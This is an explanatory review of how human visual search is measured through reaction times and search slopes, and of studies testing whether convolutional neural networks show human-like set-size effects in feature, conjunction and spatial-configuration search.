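# Convolutional neural networks as models of human visual search, and how well their reaction times match

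## How visual search is measured, and why a standard network has no reaction time

Visual search is the task of finding one thing among others, such as a fork on a crowded table or a tumour on a scan. Psychologists study it with displays of simple shapes, and for about half a century their main evidence about how vision picks out objects has been how long people take to respond. Researchers now give the same displays to convolutional neural networks, a common type of image-recognition program, to test whether the searches that are slow for people are also hard for the networks.

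### One trial and one slope

*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) described a kind of experiment that much later work has followed. On each trial, the observer rested an index finger on each of two keys and saw a white card with a spot at its centre. After one second, a card with coloured letters replaced it. The observer pressed one key if the letters included a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, and the other key if they did not. A timer started when the letters appeared and stopped at the key press.

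The green T is the target and every other letter is a distractor. The set size is the number of items in the display, including the target if there is one; Treisman and Gelade used cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. The reaction time (RT) is the time from when the display appears to when the observer responds. Experimenters plot the average RT of correct responses against set size, and the points often fall close to a straight line. The slope of that line, called the search slope, is the extra RT for each added item, in milliseconds per item.

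Two points are enough to compute one. On a line that Kieras and Meyer (2026), in *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, fitted to a large set of human data, people take 510 ms to find a target in a display of 3 items and 645 ms in a display of 18:

$$\text{search slope} = \frac{645 - 510}{18 - 3} = \frac{135}{15} = 9 \text{ ms per item}$$

The same line, extended back to zero items, meets the time axis at 483 ms. This intercept is the time taken by everything that does not depend on the number of items, such as moving the finger. It cancels when one reaction time is subtracted from another to calculate the slope, which is why psychologists put more weight on the slope than on the raw times.

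### Feature, conjunction and spatial-configuration search

In feature search, the target differs from all distractors in one simple property, such as colour or orientation. Treisman and Gelade kept the brown Ts and green Xs as distractors but asked observers to look for anything blue or any letter S. Each extra item increased reaction time by only 3.1 ms. Psychologists say the target "pops out" when reaction time barely depends on set size.

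The green T is harder to find because it shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the other Ts. Only the combination of colour and shape sets it apart, so this is a conjunction search, and its slope in the same experiment was 28.7 ms per item. The green T was harder only when there were other letters around it. With a single letter on the card, observers took 422 ms to respond to the green T, compared with 426 ms for a target with a distinctive shape and 446 ms for one with a distinctive colour.

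Slopes are usually steeper still in spatial-configuration search, where the target has the same parts as the distractors in a different arrangement. Examples include searching for a T among Ls, or for a 2 among 5s in the block digits of a pocket calculator.

Except in the easiest searches, people also take longer to report that no target is there. In Treisman and Gelade's conjunction task, the slope without a target was 67.1 ms per item, more than twice the slope with one. Most of this difference can be explained by a simple model in which the observer checks items one at a time, spends *t* milliseconds on each, and stops on reaching the target. In a display of *n* items, the observer finds the target after (*n* + 1)/2 checks on average, but has to check all *n* to conclude that it is absent. The slopes should therefore be *t*/2 with a target and *t* without. The observed ratio of the target-present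 slope to the target-absent slope was 0.43, close to the predicted 0.5, and Treisman and Gelade estimated *t* at about 60 ms.

Swapping the target and the distractors can also change how hard the search is. People easily find a tilted bar among vertical bars, but finding a vertical bar among tilted bars takes more effort. This is a search asymmetry. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, calls asymmetries a strong test because both versions use identical elements, so any difference between them must come from how the observer represents the feature. Asymmetries are useful for testing a network for the same reason.

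### The Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz data

Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz published a data set in 2010 that has become a common reference for human search times. Nine people looked for a red vertical bar among green vertical bars (the colour task), ten looked for a red vertical bar among green vertical and red horizontal bars (the conjunction task), and nine looked for a 2 among 5s. Each person completed about 4,000 trials, for a total of nearly 112,000. Each display held 3, 6, 12 or 18 items and stayed on the screen until the observer pressed a key. Half the displays contained a target. The experimenters told observers to keep their eyes on a central cross but did not track their eye movements.

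Kieras and Meyer reanalysed the trials and obtained these figures:

| Task | Slope, target present (ms per item) | Slope, target absent (ms per item) | Average rate of missed targets | Highest error rate at any set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (feature) | 1 | −1 | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Colour and orientation (conjunction) | 9 | 26 | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 2 among 5s (spatial configuration) | 43 | 95 | 4.5% | 9.3% |

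Wick gives the conjunction slopes more precisely, as 9.2 ms per item with a target and 25.7 ms without. The ratio between them is about 2.8, compared with about 2.2 for the 2-among-5s task. The one-at-a-time model predicts a ratio of exactly 2, so it is an approximation, and a rather rough one for conjunctions.

False alarms, where the observer reports a target that is not there, averaged 1.4% and hardly varied, but misses rose with set size in the two harder tasks. Reaction times alone therefore understate how much a crowded display impairs search. Kieras and Meyer complain that the field has tended to ignore these errors because they are few.

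The human slope for conjunction search also varies with the stimuli, so 9.2 ms is only one value. Treisman and Gelade found 28.7 ms with their letters. In a second experiment, they found 20.5 ms when the two colours and the two shapes were easy to tell apart and 55.1 ms when they were hard to distinguish. A fair comparison must therefore test people and the network on the same pictures.

An average also hides how individual reaction times are distributed. Most cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones. Palmer, Horowitz and colleagues (2011), in *What Are the Shapes of Response Time Distributions in Visual Search?*, examined these distributions in the same data, with about 500 trials for each person at each set size, with and without a target. In the colour task, the shape of the distribution barely changed as items were added. In the conjunction task, the distribution widened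 a little, mostly when there was no target. In the 2-among-5s task, it widened a great deal, but the fastest target-present responses took about the same time at every set size, as one would expect if observers sometimes find the target straight away.

The ex-Gaussian was the best of the four mathematical curves that Palmer and colleagues fitted. It describes a reaction time as the sum of two random parts. One follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the other follows an exponential distribution with mean *τ*. The average reaction time is *μ* + *τ*, the variance is *σ*² + *τ*², and the exponential part produces the long tail.

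They also used the data to argue against a version of the one-at-a-time model in which every inspected item adds its own exponential waiting time. The number of such components should then grow with set size, but in their fits it stayed at two or three except in the largest 2-among-5s displays without a target. They took this to rule out only that version, not serial inspection in general. In their view, no search model of the time reproduced all the details of the distributions. A network that yields one number per condition can at best match the averages.

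### What psychologists think the slopes mean

Treisman and Gelade explained the contrast between feature and conjunction search with feature integration theory. The visual system registers simple features such as colour and orientation automatically and across the whole visual field at once. Combining the features of an object requires focused attention, which moves from place to place. People can therefore find a unique colour without inspecting individual items, but they must inspect items to find a particular combination of colour and shape.

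Treisman and Gelade also distinguished serial search from slow search. In a third experiment, observers looked for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones. Only size distinguished the target, so observers did not need to combine features. Responses were slower on average than in the conjunction task, and some search times reached 3 seconds, but the curve of search time against number of items flattened instead of rising in a straight line. They concluded that a search can be hard because the items are hard to tell apart, even when observers do not check them one by one.

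The strict division into two kinds of search did not last. Wolfe (2021) recounts in *Guided Search 6.0* that experiments in the 1980s kept finding conjunction searches that were faster than the theory allowed. Someone who knows that the target is purple can skip every green item, so if half the items are green, the slope falls by half. Wolfe and two colleagues built this into a model called Guided Search in 1989. In the model, information about simple features guides attention towards likely targets, and searches differ in how well this guidance works. In pop-out, attention reaches the target first every time. In a search for a 2 among 5s, simple features cannot guide attention because the target and distractors share them.

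In version 6 of the model, five sources of information feed a "priority map" of the display: the features of the target, the conspicuousness of each item, what the observer has recently attended to, what has brought rewards, and the layout of the scene. Attention selects the highest point on the map about 20 times a second. Recognising a selected item takes more than 150 ms, so several items are being recognised at once, and the search is partly serial and partly parallel. A separate signal builds up during the trial, and when it reaches a threshold the observer gives up and answers no.

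In *Visual search and stimulus similarity*, Duncan and Humphreys (1989) rejected the divisions between serial and parallel search and between feature and conjunction search. They argued that search becomes continuously harder as the target becomes more like the distractors and as the distractors become less like one another. Their account suits work on networks well because researchers can compute similarity from a network's internal responses.

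Set-size effects may not require a limit on attention. If the visual system measures every item at once but with some random noise, each added distractor is another chance to mistake a distractor for the target, so observers will either make more errors or take longer to avoid them.

Kieras and Meyer dispute a different assumption, that attention moves while the eyes stay still. The usual argument for it runs from the slopes. The eye rests on each place for about 250 ms, and simple searches have slopes of at most about 90 ms per item, so people cannot be looking at the items one by one. But several items may be clear enough to judge from a single fixation. Kieras and Meyer simulated an observer whose chance of detecting a property depends on the size *s* of the item, in degrees of visual angle, and on its eccentricity *e*, the distance from the point the eye is looking at:

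$$P(\text{detection}) = P\big(s > N(\theta e,\ 0.5)\big)$$

Here *N*(*θe*, 0.5) is a random threshold with mean *θe* and standard deviation 0.5. Typical values of *θ* were 0.1 for colour and 0.4 for the shape of a digit. At 10 degrees from the point of gaze, the formula gives a detection rate of about 99% for a bar's colour in the Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz displays, and practically zero for a digit's shape. The simulated observer answers yes when it detects the target and no when every item looks like a distractor. Otherwise it moves its gaze to the nearest item it hasn't yet identified. With *θ* at 0.4, the simulation made on average between 1.5 and 4.0 eye movements per trial in the 2-among-5s task when there was a target, and between 2.4 and 9.1 when there was none. Its reaction times fitted the human averages well (*r*² = 0.98), although it included no shifts of attention without eye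 movements.

Their analysis also shows a weakness in the displays. Adding items to an area of fixed size pushes them closer together, and close neighbours make an item harder to recognise away from the centre of gaze, an effect called crowding. They estimate that, with the eye on the central cross, an average item has 0.1 neighbours near enough to interfere at set size 3 and 1.1 at set size 18. Some of the apparent effect of set size may therefore come from spacing, and the same doubt applies to any network tested on such displays.

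The slope can be measured reliably, but researchers disagree about what it means. Wolfe (2016), in *Visual Search Revived*, agrees that a slope alone cannot be used to classify a search as serial or parallel, but he defends slopes as evidence about the mechanism when used carefully.

### What a convolutional network does with a display

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers, with three for each pixel giving the amounts of red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies learned filters to this grid. Each filter is a small grid of numbers called weights, often 3 pixels wide and 3 high. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each value in the patch by the weight at the same position, and adds up the products. If the left column of weights is positive and the right column negative, the sum is large where a light area meets a dark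 one along a vertical edge, and zero on a blank background.

The network then moves the same filter one pixel along and repeats the sum, until it has covered the image. The result is a map of where the pattern occurs, in which each value is the output of one unit. A layer has many filters and so produces many maps. The network sets the negative values in these maps to zero before passing them to the next layer. The filters in that layer work on the maps instead of the original pixels, and can respond to combinations of edges, such as the corner of an L.

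The network applies pooling between some layers. Most commonly, it divides each map into blocks of 2 by 2 values and keeps only the largest value in each block. This halves the map's width and height, discards some information about exact position, and lets later filters cover more of the image.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it, and receptive fields grow from layer to layer. VGG-16, a widely used CNN with 16 layers of learned weights, accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels. Its receptive fields are 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 5 in the second, and 6 after the first pooling step. After the last pooling step they are 212 pixels wide, nearly the width of the image.

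The displays of Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz were 22.5 degrees across. Scaled to 224 pixels across, each degree takes up about 10 pixels and each bar measures roughly 10 by 35 pixels. A first-layer unit responds to a fragment of one bar's edge, while a unit after the last pooling step can respond to most of the display, target and distractors together. Nothing in the design keeps one item's colour and orientation separate from its neighbour's.

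The last layers of VGG-16 combine the maps into 1,000 scores, one for each category in a standard version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The weights start out random. For each training photograph, a program compares the network's scores with the correct label and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds through more than a million photographs, the network can name the objects in new ones, and researchers usually leave the weights fixed from then on. They can test this pretrained network on search displays as it is, or train it further to answer "present" or "absent".

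### A clock that does not depend on the display

One trip from the pixels to the scores is a forward pass, and it is easy to count the work it involves. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, each with 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, and applies every one of them at each of the 224 × 224 positions:

$$224 \times 224 \times 27 \times 64 \approx 86.7 \text{ million multiplications}$$

The number of operations in each layer depends on the size of its input and the size and number of its filters, not on how many items the display contains. Multiplying a weight by the value of a blank pixel is the same operation as multiplying it by the value of a red one, so displays of 4 and 32 items take the same number of operations. The number is also the same whether or not the target is present, and for feature and conjunction searches.

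Timing the computer would therefore give a search slope of zero, apart from small fluctuations in the hardware. The slope would be zero even for a 2 among 5s, where people need another 43 ms per item, and even if the network got every answer wrong. It would therefore not be evidence of pop-out. As Wick puts it, reaction time does not exist for a single forward pass. Comparing such a network with people requires another measure that can vary with the difficulty of the display.

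Researchers have tried five substitutes for reaction time. The simplest is accuracy, with a rise in errors standing in for a rise in reaction time. Researchers can also simulate eye movements. A program moves an artificial gaze around the display according to the network's responses, and the number of fixations before it reaches the target gives a search time. A third method measures how similar the network's internal features are for the target and the distractors, and predicts a slower search when they are more alike. With recurrent networks, which feed their own output back in and process one image over several time steps, researchers can count the steps before the answer settles. For vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in text, Wick counts reasoning tokens, the pieces of intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer.

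## Accuracy of networks trained to recognise objects

Researchers can measure accuracy instead of reaction time in both people and networks. Psychologists show people a display too briefly for their eyes to move, and count the errors. To give a pretrained network the same test, researchers replace its output layer with one that has two scores, "target present" and "target absent". They keep the filters in the convolutional layers fixed and train only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where each unit receives every value from the layer before it. If accuracy falls as the number of items in the display increases, the features that the network learned for recognising objects may be the cause.

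### Simple features without pop-out

*Capacity limitations of visual search in deep convolutional neural networks* (Põder, 2017) tested whether features that pop out for people are also easy for AlexNet, a 2012 CNN with eight layers of learned weights. Some experiments used four simple features as targets, and others required the network to tell apart Ts rotated to different angles. The displays held 1, 2, 4 or 8 items, and each experiment used 9,600 images.

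Põder measured performance with d-prime, which expresses how well an observer tells two cases apart in units of the observer's internal noise:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the hit rate, the share of displays with a target for which the observer answers "present". *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of displays without a target for which the observer answers "present". The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d-prime of about 2, and an observer who guesses has a d-prime of 0.

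On a plot of the logarithm of d-prime against the logarithm of set size, the points fell along a line that dropped with a slope of about 0.6 for every task. D-prime therefore shrinks as a power of the number of items:

$$\frac{d'(8)}{d'(1)} = 8^{-0.6} \approx 0.29$$

An early version of *Capacity Limitations of Visual Search in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Põder, 2022, *Neural Computation*) reported that d-prime was about 3.5 times smaller with eight items than with one. The loss was as large for simple features as for rotated Ts. Simple features pop out for people and rotated Ts do not, so Põder called the result a qualitative difference from human performance. A 2021 revision tested three pretrained networks and reached the same conclusion.

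Põder (2021) reported a similar result in *CNN-based search model underestimates attention guidance by simple visual features*, which tested a model that uses a CNN's features to direct attention. On feature and conjunction searches that people had already done, simple features guided the model's attention much less than they guide human attention. Põder suggests this may be because the model directs attention only by resemblance to the target, so it lacks the "bottom-up" pull of an item that differs from its neighbours. Alternatively, standard CNNs may never learn the features that guide human attention.

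Research on saliency models, which are designed to compute how conspicuous each part of an image is, is relevant to the first explanation. *Do Saliency Models Detect Odd-One-Out Targets?* (2020) reports that nearly all of them respond poorly to a single odd item, in both artificial patterns and photographs. Extra training on such images did not significantly improve the CNN-based models. Adding a saliency map from current models to a network would therefore probably not produce pop-out.

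### The capacity parameter

Noise alone can produce a set-size effect, so a slope of 0.6 does not by itself show that processing capacity is limited. Suppose an observer measures each item with some random noise and answers "present" if any measurement exceeds a cut-off. If d-prime is 3 with one item, it drops to about 2 for a display of eight items, even though each item is measured as precisely as before. The log-log slope is therefore about 0.2, although this observer has unlimited capacity.

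Now suppose that capacity is fixed, so the observer has a set number of measurements to share among the items. With eight items, each gets an eighth of the measurements, and the variance of its noise is eight times as large. D-prime for a single item is then 3/√8, or about 1.1, and d-prime for the whole display is about 0.4. The log-log slope is now just under 1.

Põder fitted a capacity parameter that separates these two causes. It is 0 for unlimited capacity and 1 for fixed capacity, and the fitted values for AlexNet ran from 0.54 to 0.64. The network lost precision on each item as the number of items grew, but less than an observer with fixed capacity would. The slope also happens to be near 0.6, but it describes performance on the whole display rather than the precision of individual items.

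Soni, Srivastava and Eckstein (2024), in *Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks to Traditional Models of Covert Attention*, reached a different result when they compared the accuracy of VGG-16 with that of standard models of human search, some with capacity limits and some without. For each model, they first adjusted two feature searches, one for line angle and one for luminance, to match performance. They then combined the same angles and luminances into a conjunction search. VGG-16's set-size effects resembled those of the models with unlimited capacity and were smaller than those of the models with limits.

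The disagreement is hard to settle because the two studies used different networks and displays, and the inferred capacity also depends on the assumed decision rule. It still weakens any general claim that pretrained CNNs have a capacity limit. Soni and colleagues also found that VGG-16 lost less accuracy between feature and conjunction search than a noisy-observer model that processes the two features independently. Such models have described human accuracy in both tasks well, so the network may also lose less accuracy than people do between the two tasks.

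### A ranking of tasks that looked human

Nicholson and Prinz (2019), in *Convolutional neural networks performing a visual search task show attention-like limits*, repeated Põder's training method with AlexNet but made their own displays. They trained each network on 6,400 displays from one task and tested it on 800 others. Accuracy fell as set size increased in all three tasks, but this time the drop depended on the task. It was smallest for feature search, slightly larger for conjunction search and largest for spatial-configuration search, the same order as in humans. VGG16 gave similar results.

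Both networks were also more accurate when there was no target. Nicholson and Prinz knew of no such difference in people, but observers in the Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz experiments missed targets more often than they reported one that was not there.

In a larger, later study, *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?*, Nicholson and Prinz (2022) used AlexNet, VGG16, CORnet-Z and CORnet-S. The last two each have four blocks of layers that represent successive areas of the primate visual system. The colour, conjunction and 2-among-5s tasks had the same targets and distractors as those of Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz. Nicholson and Prinz trained each network on all three tasks together and repeated the training eight times. The ranking again resembled the human one, but they took the human ranking from the literature and did not test people on the same pictures.

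For VGG16 they also give overall accuracies. The second row of this table converts them to d-prime, on the assumption that misses and false alarms were equally common:

| VGG16 pretrained on photographs | 1 item | 2 items | 4 items | 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 97.1% | 89.8% | 79.3% |
| Approximate d-prime | 5.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The error rate rises from 0.5% to 20.7%, and d-prime falls by a factor of about 3.2, which gives a log-log slope of about 0.55, close to Põder's 0.6. The studies therefore give fairly similar estimates of how quickly a pretrained network's performance declines as items are added, but their results differ on whether that rate depends on the task.

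### Why the two rankings differ

Põder mixed the tasks differently during training than Nicholson and Prinz did, and used different stimuli and a different measure of the set-size effect.

The 2022 networks each learned several tasks at once, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. In 2019, Nicholson and Prinz trained a separate AlexNet for each task, following Põder's method, and still found the same order as in humans.

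The stimuli are a more plausible reason. Põder tried four simple features, while the feature search of Nicholson and Prinz used one very large difference, between pure red and pure green. Their hardest task used two block digits with nearly the same strokes. Similarity, which Duncan and Humphreys emphasised in human search, could also matter for a network. If so, a network could produce a human-like ranking because a red bar looks very different from a green one and a 2 looks much like a 5, whether or not it treats features and arrangements differently. A feature search with a small colour difference might be harder for the same network than a search for a T among very different letters.

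The measure matters too. Põder's slope compares d-prime values as ratios, so a task that is harder at every set size by the same factor has the same slope. Accuracy in percent behaves differently. Take two tasks with a log-log slope of exactly 0.6 and equal rates of misses and false alarms:

| Task | d-prime, 1 item | d-prime, 8 items | Accuracy, 1 item | Accuracy, 8 items | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
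| Easier | 6 | 1.7 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 19 points |
| Harder | 4 | 1.1 | 97.7% | 71.7% | 26 points |

Percent correct would rank the harder task as having the larger set-size effect, and the log-log slope would show no difference at all.

The summary score that Nicholson and Prinz used to compare their four architectures makes the problem worse. They added the error rate at one item to the absolute difference in accuracy between one item and eight. If *a*₁ and *a*₈ are the two accuracies and accuracy falls, then

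$$(1 - a_1) + (a_1 - a_8) = 1 - a_8$$

Nicholson and Prinz score each task by the networks' error rate with eight items. This ranks the tasks by how hard their most crowded displays are, not by how much each added item lowers accuracy, so the score is a poor counterpart to a human search slope. Accuracy does decline as items are added, but the human-like ranking of the tasks is weaker evidence of human-like set-size effects than it seems.

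### The effect of pretraining

Nicholson and Prinz asked whether the set-size effects came from learning on one kind of image and then being tested on another. Human vision develops on natural scenes, which look nothing like laboratory displays of coloured bars. This mismatch may cause some of the difficulty that psychologists attribute to attention.

They therefore pretrained the same four architectures on three image sets: ImageNet, photographs of real and faked faces, and chest X-rays. All the networks then showed set-size effects on the search displays. Those pretrained on X-rays also made many errors even with only one item on the screen, which suggests their features were poorly suited to coloured bars and digits in general.

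Networks that started from random weights and learned only the search task almost always had near-perfect accuracy at every set size. This remained true in most training runs when Nicholson and Prinz added seven more kinds of display, or increased the number of set sizes from four to seven. The architecture can evidently do the task without a set-size effect, at least when the displays contain no added noise.

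Freezing the filters and retraining the last layers might itself have caused the set-size effect. To check, Nicholson and Prinz pretrained networks to name the type of search display, froze the filters and trained the last layers to answer "present" or "absent". These networks were near perfect too, so the procedure alone does not produce the effect. The effect remained in networks pretrained on clip art or on a version of ImageNet that makes them rely more on shape and less on texture. With AlexNet, it also remained when the displays had a white background instead of black.

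Nicholson and Prinz's own 2019 experiments complicate this account. Accuracy on one-item displays reached its best level within a few passes through the training set, but accuracy on eight-item displays was still improving when training stopped. Larger displays also have many more possible layouts. A grid of 25 places has 25 layouts for one item and more than a million for eight. Nicholson and Prinz raised the learning rate, which controls how much each error changes the weights, and trained the network on more examples of the larger displays, while keeping the pretrained filters frozen. The set-size effects then became much smaller, and accuracy stayed high when a single AlexNet learned all three tasks.

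A set-size effect can therefore come from training the last few layers as well as from the fixed features. In 2022 Nicholson and Prinz searched for a high learning rate, used as many distinct displays as they could generate and gave every set size equal weight, which had produced the best accuracy in their preliminary tests. They still found substantial set-size effects. The two papers do not fully explain this difference, so for now the size of the effect in a pretrained network is weak evidence about its features.

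### Sensitivity to smaller differences

Near-perfect accuracy can conceal how narrowly a network has learned its task. Nicholson and Prinz examined this with a method from human psychophysics. In one version, the distractors stayed green while the target's colour varied in 12 steps from green, where it was invisible, to the red of the training displays. In another, the target was a T that they rotated by anything from 0 to 90 degrees among upright Ts. They tested 256 displays for every step and set size, using networks that had learned ten kinds of search display, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracies:

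$$P(x) = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{1 + e^{-(x-\alpha)/\beta}}$$

Here *x* runs from 0 for no difference to 1 for the full difference. *γ* is the accuracy from guessing, 0.5. At *x* = *α* the accuracy is 75%, so *α* is the threshold. *β* sets how gradually the curve rises, with accuracy climbing from 60% to 90% over a range of *x* of about 2.8*β*.

Networks trained only on search displays had *β* values below 0.1. Their accuracy therefore rose from 60% to 90% within less than 28% of the scale, and many of the curves looked like steps. Networks pretrained on ImageNet had values of up to 0.4, which varied with set size. With a *β* of 0.4, the rise from 60% to 90% would take more than the whole scale. Nicholson and Prinz thought these gradual curves looked more like those from a well-designed experiment with people. They concluded that training on search displays alone tunes a network to very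 specific features. Such a network is excellent at finding the exact red it has learned, but its accuracy changes abruptly as the target becomes less red.

Nicholson and Prinz also found the difference needed for 75% accuracy at each set size, and related the logarithm of this threshold to the logarithm of set size. Set-size effects measured this way did not differ consistently between networks with different training images, which seems inconsistent with the contrast between pretrained networks and those trained only on search displays. One explanation is that the standard red target is so far above threshold for a network trained only on search displays that its accuracy stays near 100% at every set size. The standard displays would then be too easy to reveal its set-size effect, and pretraining would change the overall difficulty more than the effect of each added item.

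### Searching photographs

If set-size effects occur because networks trained on photographs are tested on simple displays, the effects should shrink when those networks search other photographs. People search real scenes much more efficiently than arrays of separate items. Nicholson and Prinz tested this prediction with Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have drawn a box around each object from 20 categories. They chose the five most common categories as targets: person, chair, dog, cat and car. For each target, the network had to decide whether the photograph contained one. The set size was the number of boxes in the photograph, from one to five.

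In all four architectures, accuracy fell as set size increased for people, chairs and cars, but it did not fall for dogs and rose slightly for cats. Nicholson and Prinz fitted a straight line to each network's accuracy against set size. The slopes were not significantly steeper for simple displays than for photographs (*p* = 0.14 in a one-sided test).

That result does not support the mismatch explanation, but it also does not show that the two effects are equally large. The networks were trained on about 6,000 photographs and at least 38,400 simple displays, so a lack of training data could have lowered accuracy on the photographs. The count of boxes is also a rough measure of set size because it leaves out anything unlabelled in the scene. In addition, objects are probably smaller or partly hidden in a photograph with five labelled objects, compared with a photograph with one.

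Nicholson and Prinz caution that a set-size effect alone is not enough to identify the mechanism behind it. They also note that their networks produce no reaction times, and suggest recurrent networks, among other options, for producing them.

### Object detectors and the final decision

An object detector must locate and name each object. Faster R-CNN, for example, processes the image with a CNN, proposes many boxes that might contain objects, and scores each box. Nicholson and Prinz built one on the same pretrained VGG16 whose accuracy had fallen to 79.3% with eight items. They trained it on search displays with a box around every item, and counted a target as found if any proposed box overlapped it by more than 50%.

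The detector found every target at every set size, whether it could propose 1,000 boxes or only 100. When Nicholson and Prinz then required a very high score for each box and an overlap of 95%, accuracy fell only from 99.8% with one item to 98.5% with eight. They judged detectors too heavily engineered and too unlike people to be useful models of human search, and did not pursue them.

The comparison still helps show where the set-size effect arises, because a network based on VGG16 can find the target in a crowded display if it examines separate regions before it decides. However, the detector had easier conditions. It was given the location of every item during training, and the test credited it for a box on the target without penalising boxes elsewhere. The score therefore does not measure whether the network can reject every distractor, which it must do to answer "absent" correctly.

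Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) ran a cleaner test on a newer network, SigLIP, in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*. They froze the network and changed only how they read out its features. SigLIP is a transformer, not a CNN. It divides the image into 729 patches and produces a list of numbers for each. The task was to name the colour and shape of one small target, such as a red circle, among 10 to 50 distractors, some of which shared its colour and some its shape.

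One readout averaged the numbers over all patches before making a decision. Another learned to weight some patches more than others, without being told where the target was. Both scored at least 99.6% when the target was alone. For crowded displays, Michalkiewicz and colleagues used a stricter test with pairs of images. In the second image, the target had swapped its colour, its shape or both with another object, so the mix of colours and shapes stayed the same. The readout had to get both images right, which guessing would achieve on 2.8% of pairs. The averaging readout was right on 3.5% of pairs and the weighted readout on 93.5%.

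A short calculation explains the failure of the averaging readout. If a change to the target alters *M* of the *N* patches by an average amount Δ, the average over the image changes by only

$$\frac{M}{N}\,\Delta$$

The target was about as wide as one patch, so it overlapped at most four of the 729 patches, and averaging over all of them shrank the change it caused to about half a percent of its original size. Each distractor also added variation. A large set-size effect can therefore appear even when the frozen features represent the target well.

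This does not carry over directly to the studies with CNNs. The convolutional layers of VGG16 end in a 7 by 7 grid of positions, and the fully connected layers can weight each position differently, so they do not have to average. But they have to learn to recognise the target separately at each position, and the training curves from 2019 suggest that this takes longer for crowded displays. Põder's capacity limit could lie in these layers as well as in the features. Repeating the comparison of readouts with AlexNet or VGG16 would help to separate the two.

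### Targets that are too large

Detectors find targets in crowded displays more accurately than pretrained classifiers do, but they avoid some mistakes that people make. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) asked 60 people to look for objects such as a toothbrush or a parking meter in 42 computer-generated scenes. The observers had one second to search each scene and could move their eyes freely. In some scenes, the target was three to four times too large for its surroundings.

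People missed giant targets more often than targets of normal size (d-prime was 1.68 and 2.09, respectively), although larger objects should be easier to see. When Eckstein and colleagues enlarged the whole scene along with the target, people found it almost every time, so the target's size on the screen was not the reason. Even when their gaze landed within 2 degrees of the target, people missed 24% of the giant targets and 12% of the normal ones, so failing to look in the right place does not fully explain the difference. The disadvantage for giant targets shrank in the last of five blocks of trials, which suggests that people were learning to expect unusual sizes.

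Eckstein and colleagues then tested three detectors, Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO, on 12 of the scenes and 31 others. The detectors did not assign the target a lower probability when it was giant. The human results are hit rates and the network results are probabilities, mostly from different images, so the numbers can't be compared directly. The direction of the effect still clearly differs between people and detectors.

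Eckstein and colleagues argue that people miss giant targets because they use the rest of the scene to judge how large the target ought to be, and quickly dismiss objects of the wrong size. The detectors they tested lack this useful strategy, which makes them less accurate in other cases. In one photograph, Faster R-CNN gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near someone's hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was about five times as large as the hand. When 60 other people saw this and similar photographs for one second each, they rarely made such mistakes.

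## Accuracy of networks trained on the search task itself

A pretrained network searches with filters it learned from photographs, so a set-size effect could come from features learned for another task. Training all of a network's weights on search displays rules out that explanation. Random noise could still produce the effect, because it lowers accuracy in crowded displays even for an observer with no limit on attention.

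### How noise lowers accuracy

The simplest noisy observer takes one reading from each item and answers "present" if any reading exceeds a criterion *c*. A distractor's readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target's follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of *d′*. With *n* items, the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* are

$$H = 1 - \Phi(c - d')\,\Phi(c)^{\,n-1} \qquad\qquad F = 1 - \Phi(c)^{\,n}$$

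where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The observer misses a target only if the target's reading and all the distractors' readings fall below the criterion. If d-prime is 2.5 for each item and half the displays contain a target, the formulas give these results:

| Items | Criterion | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 84% | 7% | 89% |
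| 8 | 1.5 | 90% | 42% | 74% |
| 8 | 2.2 | 65% | 11% | 77% |

Accuracy falls by 15 points between one item and eight. Each distractor has a 7% chance of exceeding the criterion of 1.5, so false alarms are much more likely with eight distractors than with one. Hits also rise a little, because a distractor sometimes exceeds the criterion when the target does not. A stricter criterion of 2.2 prevents most of the false alarms but misses more targets. The best criterion, about 1.95, raises accuracy only to 78%.

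The same noise can lengthen reaction times. To be as accurate with eight items as with one, the observer needs a d-prime of about 3.3 for each item instead of 2.5. If the observer averages its readings over time, d-prime grows with the square root of viewing time, so the observer has to look (3.3/2.5)² ≈ 1.7 times as long.

### Why conjunctions lose more

The noise account also has to explain why people find conjunctions harder than single features. Eckstein (1998) tested one explanation, a model in which separate groups of cells measure each feature, each with its own noise, and the observer averages the two readings for every item.

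Take a target that differs from one kind of distractor in contrast and from the other kind in orientation. Averaging halves the gap in contrast between the target and the first kind, because the orientation reading adds nothing to it. The noise shrinks only by a factor of √2, so

$$d'_{\text{conjunction}} = \frac{d'_{\text{feature}}/2}{1/\sqrt{2}} = \frac{d'_{\text{feature}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A d-prime of 3.4 in feature search therefore becomes 2.4 in conjunction search, and the lower value produces a larger set-size effect.

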